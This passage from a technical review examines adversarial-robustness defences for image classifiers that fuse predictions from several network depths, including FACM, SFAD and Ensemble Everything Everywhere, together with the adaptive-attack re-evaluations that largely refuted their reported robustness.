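The detector also limits the score. On ResNet-20, it caught 80.28% of the attacked images and left the rest to the unmodified network, which was right on only 4.91% of all attacked images. The vote must therefore have been right on between 49% and 55% of the flagged images. That is well below what Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes achieved through most of ResNet152, and the useful blocks here are all in the first half of the network. Class centres are cruder than trained probes, which could explain some of the difference.

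The attack targeted only the network's normal output, not the vote. Sun and colleagues also chose the blocks by their accuracy on attacked images, apparently from the test set, and set the threshold to separate clean images from attacked ones. The system is therefore tuned to this attack, although they describe it as using no prior information about attacks. In their comparison, adversarial training did better, scoring 52.94% on ResNet-20 and 50.74% on ResNet-18. If they attacked those networks directly, as is usual, that test was also harder.

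### Varying the depth of a single module

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, also vary depth, but they insert one small module, an adapter, at a single depth of a WideResNet rather than fusing blocks. They train the adapter to keep the parts of the features that survive an attack. To save time, they add the training perturbations to intermediate features instead of to the image.

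Most of the apparent effect of the perturbation's depth seems to come from its size. When its size relative to the features was the same at each layer, accuracy under PGD was 97.1% after training with perturbations at the first layer, 71.2% at the second and 39.5% at the third. Training at the third layer gave 93.1% in the main experiments, which appear to use a larger perturbation there.

Wu and colleagues compared two positions for the adapter, but only by training time and by how well it separated robust features from fragile ones. They don't report robust accuracy for either position, so the experiment gives little indication of which block holds the most useful evidence.

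### How many modules to combine

FACM uses more depths than either of these systems. On CIFAR, Yang and colleagues applied it to a WideResNet with four blocks. Each of FACM's models either combines the network's output with the output of one linear head or repairs the image first. For each image, a decision module assigns a weight to every model, draws $\tau$ of them at random according to those weights, and averages their outputs.

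In FACM, $\tau$ is the closest equivalent to the number of blocks, but the two don't match exactly because the draw can include the original network and a single repair model may use the outputs of several heads.

After ordinary training, a larger $\tau$ steadily raised accuracy on clean images and against NATTACK, a black-box attack that searches for a distribution of adversarial examples. Accuracy under other attacks rose on some datasets and fell on others. Yang and colleagues used $\tau = 3$ in their main CIFAR tests and $\tau = 1$ on MNIST.

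Adding only the heads to an adversarially trained network gave more consistent results. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger $\tau$ raised accuracy on clean images and under attacks such as FGSM and PGD, but mostly lowered it under Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and black-box attacks. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and steps just over it.

Averaging more models makes each prediction less random. If the protection against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool came from the extra depths, averaging more of them should have helped. The fall in robustness suggests that some of the protection came from randomness, which can easily change the prediction for an adversarial example that has barely crossed a decision boundary.

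The repair models, which each receive the image and the outputs of the first $i$ heads, also provide some evidence about how many heads to use. Under FGSM attacks on the original network, models that used only a few early heads did better than a model that used none on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and about as well on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues argue that a repair model struggles to recover an image if the attack has already changed the outputs of the heads it relies on. On that view, adding deeper heads can do harm if the attack has changed their outputs.

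More heads should help most when they make different mistakes. To measure this, Yang and colleagues compared the sets of images, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that two models classify correctly:

$$\xi = \frac{|R_1 \cup R_2| - |R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}.$$

$\xi$ rose as FGSM got stronger, and they concluded that the models become more diverse under stronger attacks. But $\xi$ also rises because accuracy falls. For two models with independent errors, it is 0.18 when each is right on 90% of images and 0.82 when each is right on 30%. The rise therefore doesn't show that extra heads become more useful.

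### Accuracy with and without knowledge of the added parts

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for the three systems. The networks and attack settings differ between studies, so scores can be compared only within a study.

| Blocks used | Attack | Budget | Attack on the unmodified network | Attack that includes the added parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: three models drawn from all depths | FGSM | 8/255 | 48.43 | 26.00 |
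| The same | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 10.67 | 0.66 |
| The same | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | none stated | 29.51 | 17.71 |
| Sun and colleagues: blocks 3 and 4 of ResNet-20 | AutoPGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 43.00 | not tested |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 of ResNet-20 | AutoPGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 44.17 | not tested |
| Blocks 3 and 4 of ResNet-18 | AutoPGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 45.12 | not tested |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 of ResNet-18 | AutoPGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 46.10 | not tested |
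| Wu and colleagues: one adapter, no fusion | PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 93.1 | 5.3 |
| The same | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | stated as 1 | 46.5 | 22.9 |

The original network in FACM scored 9.69% against FGSM, 0% against PGD and 9.59% against Carlini-Wagner. FACM improved all three scores when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, FACM scored only 0.66% against PGD on CIFAR-10, 0.32% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on MNIST. The adapter's score against PGD also fell from 93.1% to 5.3%.

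Even FACM's scores in the last column may be too high. Yang and colleagues computed these attacks on an average of all the models, although each prediction uses a random selection. They acknowledge that this makes the test almost a transferred attack. At a smaller budget of 2/255, FACM scored 60.26% against FGSM when the attack included the added parts and 49.61% when it ignored them. Against PGD, the scores were 32.86% and 25.93%. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as much damage, so the attack on the average was probably weak. They describe no attempt to average gradients over the random draws.

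They also added the linear heads, without the repair models, to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Fusion made no measurable difference to accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest test at 8/255. Accuracy was 47.2% without the heads and 47.1% with them on CIFAR-10, and 21.7% and 22.0% on CIFAR-100.

The heads raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.54% to 61.78% against a version of Carlini-Wagner with the same per-pixel limit. AutoAttack had already found errors on 52.9% of images within that limit, so the higher score shows only that this version of Carlini-Wagner missed many of them.

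On MNIST, the heads appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.7% to 52.9%. But Square Attack alone had reduced the network without heads to 19.7% at the same budget. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack should have been no higher than that, apart from sampling differences. The AutoAttack run may have been incomplete.

### Does stopping near the boundary explain the difference?

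At its default setting, Carlini-Wagner stops just past the decision boundary of the network it targets, so its examples may leave earlier features almost intact for a fused network to use. PGD can use the whole perturbation budget. FGSM also uses the whole budget, but in a single step, so much of the perturbation may be wasted.

If this is why attacks differ, a fused network should do best against transferred examples from attacks that stop near the boundary, less well against FGSM, and worst against PGD. Yang and colleagues' tests on the unmodified network let us check this prediction. The table shows FACM's accuracy in percent.

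| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.67 | 19.71 | 8.08 |
| FGSM | 48.43 | 24.06 | 22.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner with a per-pixel limit | 51.87 | 35.71 | 72.09 |
| DeepFool | 79.70 | 55.62 | 86.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 29.51 | 12.76 | 47.62 |

The first four attacks follow the predicted order on all three datasets. DeepFool supports the prediction most clearly because it is designed to stop just past the decision boundary. FACM corrected most of DeepFool's examples, but when DeepFool targeted FACM itself, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.70% to 12.24%.

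The $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack does not fit. It did more damage than FGSM on both CIFAR datasets, and more than PGD on CIFAR-100.

The attack's settings may explain this. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and search over $w$ with Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes every $w$ by about the learning rate. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.2 on CIFAR, enough to move a mid-grey pixel by about 0.1, or 25/255, in one step. They allowed only ten steps, which may have been too few to bring the image back near the boundary. On MNIST, where they allowed 50 steps, the attack did less damage than FGSM, which fits this explanation. They don't report perturbation sizes, so this remains a guess.

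Wu and colleagues found another exception. Four versions of their system scored between 93% and 99% against PGD examples computed without the adapter, but only between 46.5% and 79.3% against Carlini-Wagner examples, although the boundary explanation predicts higher scores against Carlini-Wagner.

Training probably explains much of this reversal. The adapters learned from PGD perturbations computed on the same kind of network, and one version classified 97.9% of PGD images correctly but only 94.3% of clean ones. PGD uses the true label to set the direction of its perturbations, so an adapter trained on them may learn to recover the label. Carlini-Wagner perturbations have a different pattern. Six of the seven other defences in the same test scored higher against Carlini-Wagner than against the $L_2$ version of PGD, though two of them by less than half a point. The ranking of attacks therefore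 depends on the perturbations used to train a defence as well as on where each attack stops.

Wu and colleagues' white-box Carlini-Wagner score is also doubtful. AutoAttack with an $L_2$ budget of 1 left 2.9% accuracy, while Carlini-Wagner left 22.9%. Either the Carlini-Wagner search missed many successful perturbations, or the two attacks had different limits on perturbation size.

The measurements Yun, Asadi and their colleagues made inside other networks fit the boundary explanation better, but the attacks they studied targeted the ordinary output. An attacker who targets the fused classifier can instead stop just past that classifier's boundary.

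### Detecting attacks from the last few layers

In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges varied the number of layers in SFAD, a detector. SFAD has to reject attacked images, but it doesn't have to classify them correctly, as a fused classifier does.

SFAD attaches a small classifier to each of the last $N$ layers, usually three, and feeds their predictions into one more classifier. It rejects an image if any of these classifiers is too uncertain or if the final one's prediction differs from the network's. The thresholds are set to reject about 10% of clean images.

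On CIFAR-10, using more than one layer improved the results against every attack tested. On MNIST, it helped only against PGD with budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 and against two black-box attacks. This is evidence that earlier layers can reveal an attack that the last layer doesn't. But each extra layer also adds a classifier, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of having more classifiers.

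SFAD's score counts an attacked image as a success if the detector rejects it or the network classifies it correctly. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent.

| Attack | Budget | Rejected or classified correctly | Classified correctly without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 79.01 | 6.94 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 57.91 | 0.34 |
| Carlini-Wagner | not given | 90.02 | 20.09 |

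Larger FGSM perturbations are easier to detect, so the first score rises with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.4, the detector rejected every image and the system classified none correctly. Results like these can't show how many blocks a fused classifier needs to recover the true class.

Aldahdooh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network but not the detector. They also tested a high-confidence version of Carlini-Wagner, which is designed to push examples well past the decision boundary. Among CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network, SFAD rejected 87.38% from the ordinary attack but only 40.32% from the high-confidence one. This gap fits the idea that examples near a boundary are easier to handle. However, the attacks differed in more than confidence, because the ordinary one measured distance by the largest pixel change and the high-confidence one used $L_2$ distance.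 On MNIST, SFAD rejected at least 97.8% of the successful examples from either attack.

### A test that separates depth, number and attack

None of these four studies compares several sets of blocks under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the fused classifier. A controlled comparison would use one trained network with a linear head after each block, and freeze the network and heads so that only the set of blocks varies. It would also repeat the test on an adversarially trained network, because the ordinary one may fail against PGD whichever blocks it uses.

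Researchers with an eight-block network could compare early, middle and late pairs of blocks, then sets of four at different depths, and finally all eight. Comparing sets of the same size would show which depths matter, and enlarging a set would show the value of additional blocks. As a control, they would put the same number of heads on the last block alone. They would choose the best set on separate validation images and repeat the training several times, because a gain of one point, like the one from Sun and colleagues' third voter, could easily disappear.

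The researchers would run every attack twice on each set of blocks, computing it once on the last head and once on the fused scores. For FGSM and PGD, they would report accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, using enough PGD steps and restarts that adding more would not change the result. For Carlini-Wagner, they would report the typical distance to a successful adversarial example.

The researchers could also use the same network to test the boundary explanation. They would compute Carlini-Wagner examples on the last head with increasing values of $\kappa$, which sets the margin by which the wrong class must lead, and measure the fused classifier's accuracy on them. If fusion corrects only examples that have barely crossed the boundary, this accuracy should fall quickly as $\kappa$ rises.

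## Ensemble Everything Everywhere and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a fused classifier around their probe results, named it Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and presented it in a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Its scores were close to the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, apparently without any adversarial training. A long series of attacks aimed at its fusion rule later removed most of that robustness, although the first published version of those attacks contained a serious error.

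### Noisy copies and many heads

The defence processes a CIFAR image in four steps:

1. It makes four copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise to each, enlarges them all to the same size and adds noise again. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
2. It stacks the copies into one input with twelve channels, which a ResNet processes in a single pass.
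3. Linear heads at many depths each predict the class.
4. CrossMax combines the heads' scores. For each class it uses the third-highest score after the two subtractions.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for the first step from human vision, in which small involuntary eye movements keep shifting the image on the retina.

Like Xie and colleagues' averaging filters, downscaling weakens attacks that rely on fine-grained perturbations but not those that use smooth ones. Each pixel of the smallest copy covers 64 pixels of the original, so random changes of 8/255 would typically average out to about 1/255.

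The noise typically changes a pixel value by at least three times as much as the attacker is allowed to. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give its strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the effects of noise on different pixels mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, noise of strength 0.1 would typically shift the score by only about $5.5m$, compared with $96m$ for an attack at 8/255. The noise is too weak to hide the effect of a well-aimed perturbation, but it can make it harder for the attacker to find a good direction.

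### How much layer fusion added

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, then tested several versions with AutoAttack's setting for randomised classifiers at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "Three checkpoints" means copies of the same network saved after each of its last three passes through the training data, combined by CrossMax without intermediate heads.

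| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution backbone | 41.44 | 46.88 | 25.00 | 37.50 |
| Three checkpoints | 67.97 | not given | 47.66 | not given |
| Self-ensemble across layers | 53.12 | 67.94 | 46.29 | 47.85 |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88 | 78.13 | 48.16 | 51.28 |

At the time, the best leaderboard scores were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, both from adversarially trained networks. The claim of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training comes from the last row.

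Layer fusion accounts for only part of those scores. Added to the backbone alone, it raised robust accuracy by 11.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 on CIFAR-100. But three checkpoints without layer fusion reached 67.97% and 47.66%, and three self-ensembles improved on them by only 3.9 and 0.5 points. This difference may not come from layer fusion, because the three self-ensembles came from separate training runs, which probably differ more than checkpoints from a single run.

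Most of these scores come from 128 test images, so each has a standard error of about four points. Without adversarial training, the gain from adding layers to the CIFAR-100 backbone is clearly larger than the sampling error, but the 3.9-point gain over three checkpoints on CIFAR-10 could be sampling error. The 71.88% score is too uncertain to show where the defence would rank among the leading defences.

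For the adversarially trained versions, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used FGSM with a budget of 8/255 for only a few passes through the data. Layer fusion then raised accuracy under attack by 21.1 points for the CIFAR-10 backbone and 10.4 for the CIFAR-100 one. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 and 3.8 points, respectively.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also reports a ResNet18 trained from scratch, to check that ImageNet pretraining was not responsible for the robustness. As a self-ensemble, this network scored 64.06% on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images under attack and 76.94% on clean images. The paper gives no score for the network without its intermediate heads, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer fusion.

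### Two ways to score a random classifier

The original results already gave reason to doubt the headline scores. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list the accuracy under each of the two attacks in the randomised AutoAttack, and those figures are lower. The CIFAR-10 backbone scored 41.44% overall but 21.88% under the second attack. The three self-ensembles for CIFAR-100 scored 48.16% overall but 37.32% under the second attack, which is below the leaderboard's best score of 42.67%.

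AutoAttack's overall score normally can't be higher than the lowest score under any of its attacks. The headline figures appear to measure something else, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as accuracy when the attacked images are run through the network again, with fresh noise each time. An image that fooled the network during the attack may then count as correct with the new noise.

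Scoring a randomised classifier with fresh noise is reasonable, because a real attacker can't choose the draw. But it requires an attack that finds images that reliably fool the network. AutoAttack's second attack skips images on which the first has already succeeded, even if that success depended on one unlucky draw of the noise. For the backbone, the two ways of scoring differed by about a fifth of the test images.

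### The evidence against gradient masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. They replaced CrossMax's third step with an ordinary mean in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, and the network kept much of its robust accuracy. They reasoned that if CrossMax had only been hiding the gradients, removing part of it should have made this accuracy collapse.

That comparison can miss masking, because the network's adversarial training may give the mean version some real robustness and the random inputs make both versions harder to attack. The comparison also leaves out the most informative test, which is to run the CrossMax version on adversarial examples made for the mean version.

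Fort and Lakshminarayanan also saw a sign of robustness in the images they generated with their model. When they changed a plain grey image to raise the model's score for a class, the result resembled that class, as it tends to with adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks usually produce something like static.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, replied that recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness. To see why an attack might produce good pictures and still fail at 8/255, they plotted the loss around a test image $x$,

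$$J(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2),$$

where $d_1$ points towards an adversarial example and $d_2$ is a random direction at right angles to it. With the defence running normally, the surface was covered in spikes, and a search that follows the gradient could stop at any of many local minima.

Using the same random draw every time made the loss surface much smoother, which showed that most of the spikes came from the randomness. Averaging the loss over many draws gave a stable broad shape with only small spikes. This suggests why the grey-image experiment looked so convincing. An attacker who can change the image freely can follow the broad slope, but small spikes matter much more when changes are limited to 8/255.

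Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022. The tester discards the network's final layer and trains a new one so that every test image has a nearby image with a different predicted class. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, and any adequate attack should find it. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time, so its failure to fool the real defence was poor evidence that no adversarial example existed.

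### Attacking the average of the heads

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code. They strengthened the attack in stages and tested each stage on 100 images, averaging over ten runs because the defence is random. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
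| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the mean of the heads, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Best combined attack, revised paper | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD was a stronger attack than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps sample many random draws and partly average out the noise. On CIFAR-10, the single change that lowered accuracy most was attacking a simpler copy of the defence. The re-evaluation replaced CrossMax with the mean of the heads' logits, computed adversarial examples on that copy, and tested them on the original. The strongest version of the attack by itself left 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best combination of attacks left 10.9%.

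CrossMax's formula helps explain why the detour worked. Let $a_{l,t}$ be the score of a wrong class $t$ at head $l$ after the first subtraction. The fused score of $t$ is then

$$F_t = a_{p,t} - a_{q,t},$$

where $q$ is the head that gives $t$ its highest score and $p$ is the head that gives it its $k$-th highest. No other head affects $F_t$ until the order changes.

Suppose truck's three highest scores, each from a different head, are −1, −4 and −6, and $k = 3$. The fused score is $-6 - (-1) = -5$. The attacker can raise it and make real progress by raising truck's score at the third head. But lowering truck's score at the first head from −1 to −2 also raises the fused score by 1, to −4, even though that head was the closest to predicting truck. An attack that follows this gradient can therefore undo its own progress.

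The mean doesn't have this problem because every head contributes to it, and any increase in truck's score relative to the true class counts as progress for the attack. Both versions also have the same blocks and heads, so an image that makes most heads score truck highest will usually fool either one.

Attacks on the mean could still have failed to transfer if they had relied on one overconfident head, which CrossMax would largely ignore. The drop to 32.6% suggests that they often changed the outputs of several heads instead. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attacks on the remaining images had only narrowly failed to transfer. In the first version of their paper, they restored CrossMax and ran a few more steps of PGD on those images, because CrossMax's gradients are more useful close to a successful attack.

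Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein found a similar transfer attack at about the same time and described it in a public comment on the original paper. The two groups then wrote the revised evaluation together. Because they found the same weakness independently, it is less likely to be the result of a mistake in one team's set-up.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

The first version of the re-evaluation reported much lower final scores, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some of the perturbations behind those scores were far too large.

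The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but it measured that change from the image that the previous round had produced. If $x^{(n)}$ is the image after round $n$ and $x^{(0)}$ is the original, the code enforced the first of these limits when it should have enforced the second:

$$\|x^{(n)} - x^{(n-1)}\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \|x^{(n)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

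The first limit allows the total change to grow to $n\epsilon$ after $n$ rounds. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than half the range of pixel values. One image he reproduces has a plainly visible change of 83/255.

Fort found the error before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Jie Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort published his note in January 2025. The revised re-evaluation replaced the faulty attack with one that stays within the budget.

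The correction matters most on CIFAR-100, where the final score rose from 0.3% to 13.6%. Even with the correction, the original claim does not hold. On CIFAR-10, the scores down to 27.5% are the same in both versions of the paper, so the error seems to have affected only the later stages. By then, the attack had already removed more than half of the robust accuracy that AutoAttack reported.

### Fort's reading of the remaining robustness

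Fort argues that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness when the attacker stays within the budget. He objects that Zhang and colleagues tested a quick demonstration version. He ran his own adaptive attack on a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers with heads in his ResNet152, and the ensemble kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls the figure preliminary and doesn't give the number of images or describe the attack's steps.

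Under AutoAttack, however, the demonstration version scored higher than the single self-ensemble in the original paper, with 61.8% against 53.12% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% against 46.29% on CIFAR-100. Using all 54 layers may make the defence harder to break, but Fort's result doesn't establish this, because his attacks and networks both differed from those Zhang and colleagues used.

Fort's second argument is that if an attacked picture really has come to look like a road, it is odd to call the network's answer of "road" an error. Some perturbations within 8/255 seemed to change what people saw as well as what the network predicted. During a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience attacked pictures of a house and of the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience chose road for the house, and the audience consistently chose mountain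 for the sea, as the network had.

Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Fort chose them from successful attacks. CIFAR images are also so small that people may misread some even without an attack. A proper test would show viewers a random sample of clean and attacked images, without saying which were attacked, and let them choose among all 100 classes.

The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench still classifies 42.66% of test images correctly under the strongest known attacks at 8/255, so at least those images seem to keep enough evidence of the true class for a network to use. Changed appearances are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 42.66% and a score slightly above 20%. They could explain some of the images that every network gets wrong.

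### What the re-evaluation refuted

The re-evaluation refutes the claimed size of the gain, at least for the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, the remaining accuracy under attack is 10.9%, with a standard error of about three points, so it is not clearly better than the 10% that a program would score by giving every image the same label. On CIFAR-100, such a program would score 1%, so the remaining 13.6% does reflect some robustness, though much less than adversarial training provides.

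The re-evaluation doesn't refute the probe results, which Fort also presented in a companion workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024). Zhang and colleagues attacked the combination of heads, so their experiment provides little evidence about an attack that targets only the last head. Heads at different depths may well err differently when the attacker has no reason to make them err together.

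The step from that observation to a defence failed. Zhang and colleagues found perturbations within the usual budget that were consistent enough across the layers to defeat CrossMax on roughly nine in ten CIFAR-10 images.

An attack may be "consistent enough" to succeed without being close to consistent at every depth, since three wrong heads can defeat CrossMax when $k = 3$. A different fusion rule might make better use of any heads that are still right, but an attacker would then adapt to that rule too.

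The re-evaluation also attacked the defence as a whole. Nobody knows how the multi-resolution backbone would score by itself under the same adaptive attack, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 10.9% and 13.6% comes from the noisy inputs and how much from the layer fusion. Fusion may contribute a few points or none.

Zhang and colleagues could not attack the networks behind the 72%, 78% and 51% scores, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release their larger models or the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained versions would probably keep more accuracy than the models they broke, because adversarial training gives robustness even without fusion. To show that fusion adds to that robustness, someone would have to attack an adversarially trained backbone and its self-ensemble equally hard. The published gap of 21 points on CIFAR-10 was measured with AutoAttack, which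 greatly overestimated the robustness of the released version.

### Follow-ups and the leaderboard in 2026

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis from ETH Zurich and TU Wien, offers a partly independent view. Jabary used Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code to build ensembles from the intermediate layers of a ResNet, with similar noise during training. He found the approach promising but concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was out of reach without adversarial training. The Hugging Face model card for his trained network, *self ensembling resnet152*, gives a difference of only 1–2% between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ in CrossMax, so the choice of $k$ probably matters little for these networks, at least outside an adaptive attack.

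Fort has continued to work on robustness. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists one conference paper by him for 2025, on attacks against language models, and one for 2026, on using more computation at test time to improve robustness. Neither title mentions this defence.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found a different problem with ensembles. It tests vision-language models that use several image encoders at once, and concludes that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the whole system. An attacker who makes one encoder's features misleading enough may not need to defeat the rest. The encoders are separate networks, not different depths of one network, but the finding is a warning against assuming that weak members of an ensemble will protect one another.

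None of the leading entries on RobustBench is described as fusing features from several depths. In early April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry was a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The CIFAR-100 leader was another large WideResNet, trained with 50 million synthetic images. Several entries near the top combine two separate networks, usually an accurate one and a robust one.

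Ensemble Everything Everywhere is on neither list. RobustBench's entry rules exclude classifiers with random components, on the grounds that such defences often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust. A version with fixed noise could meet that rule, but it would not have the main source of the spikes that Zhang and colleagues found.

MeanSparse, a method on the leaderboard, is a smaller example of a gain that disappeared under an adaptive attack. It suppresses small variations of activations around their average in an already trained network. The table compares three adversarially trained networks with and without MeanSparse, in percent.

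| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised each network's score by between one and about two points. The adaptive attack replaced its operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and all three networks then scored slightly lower than they had without MeanSparse.
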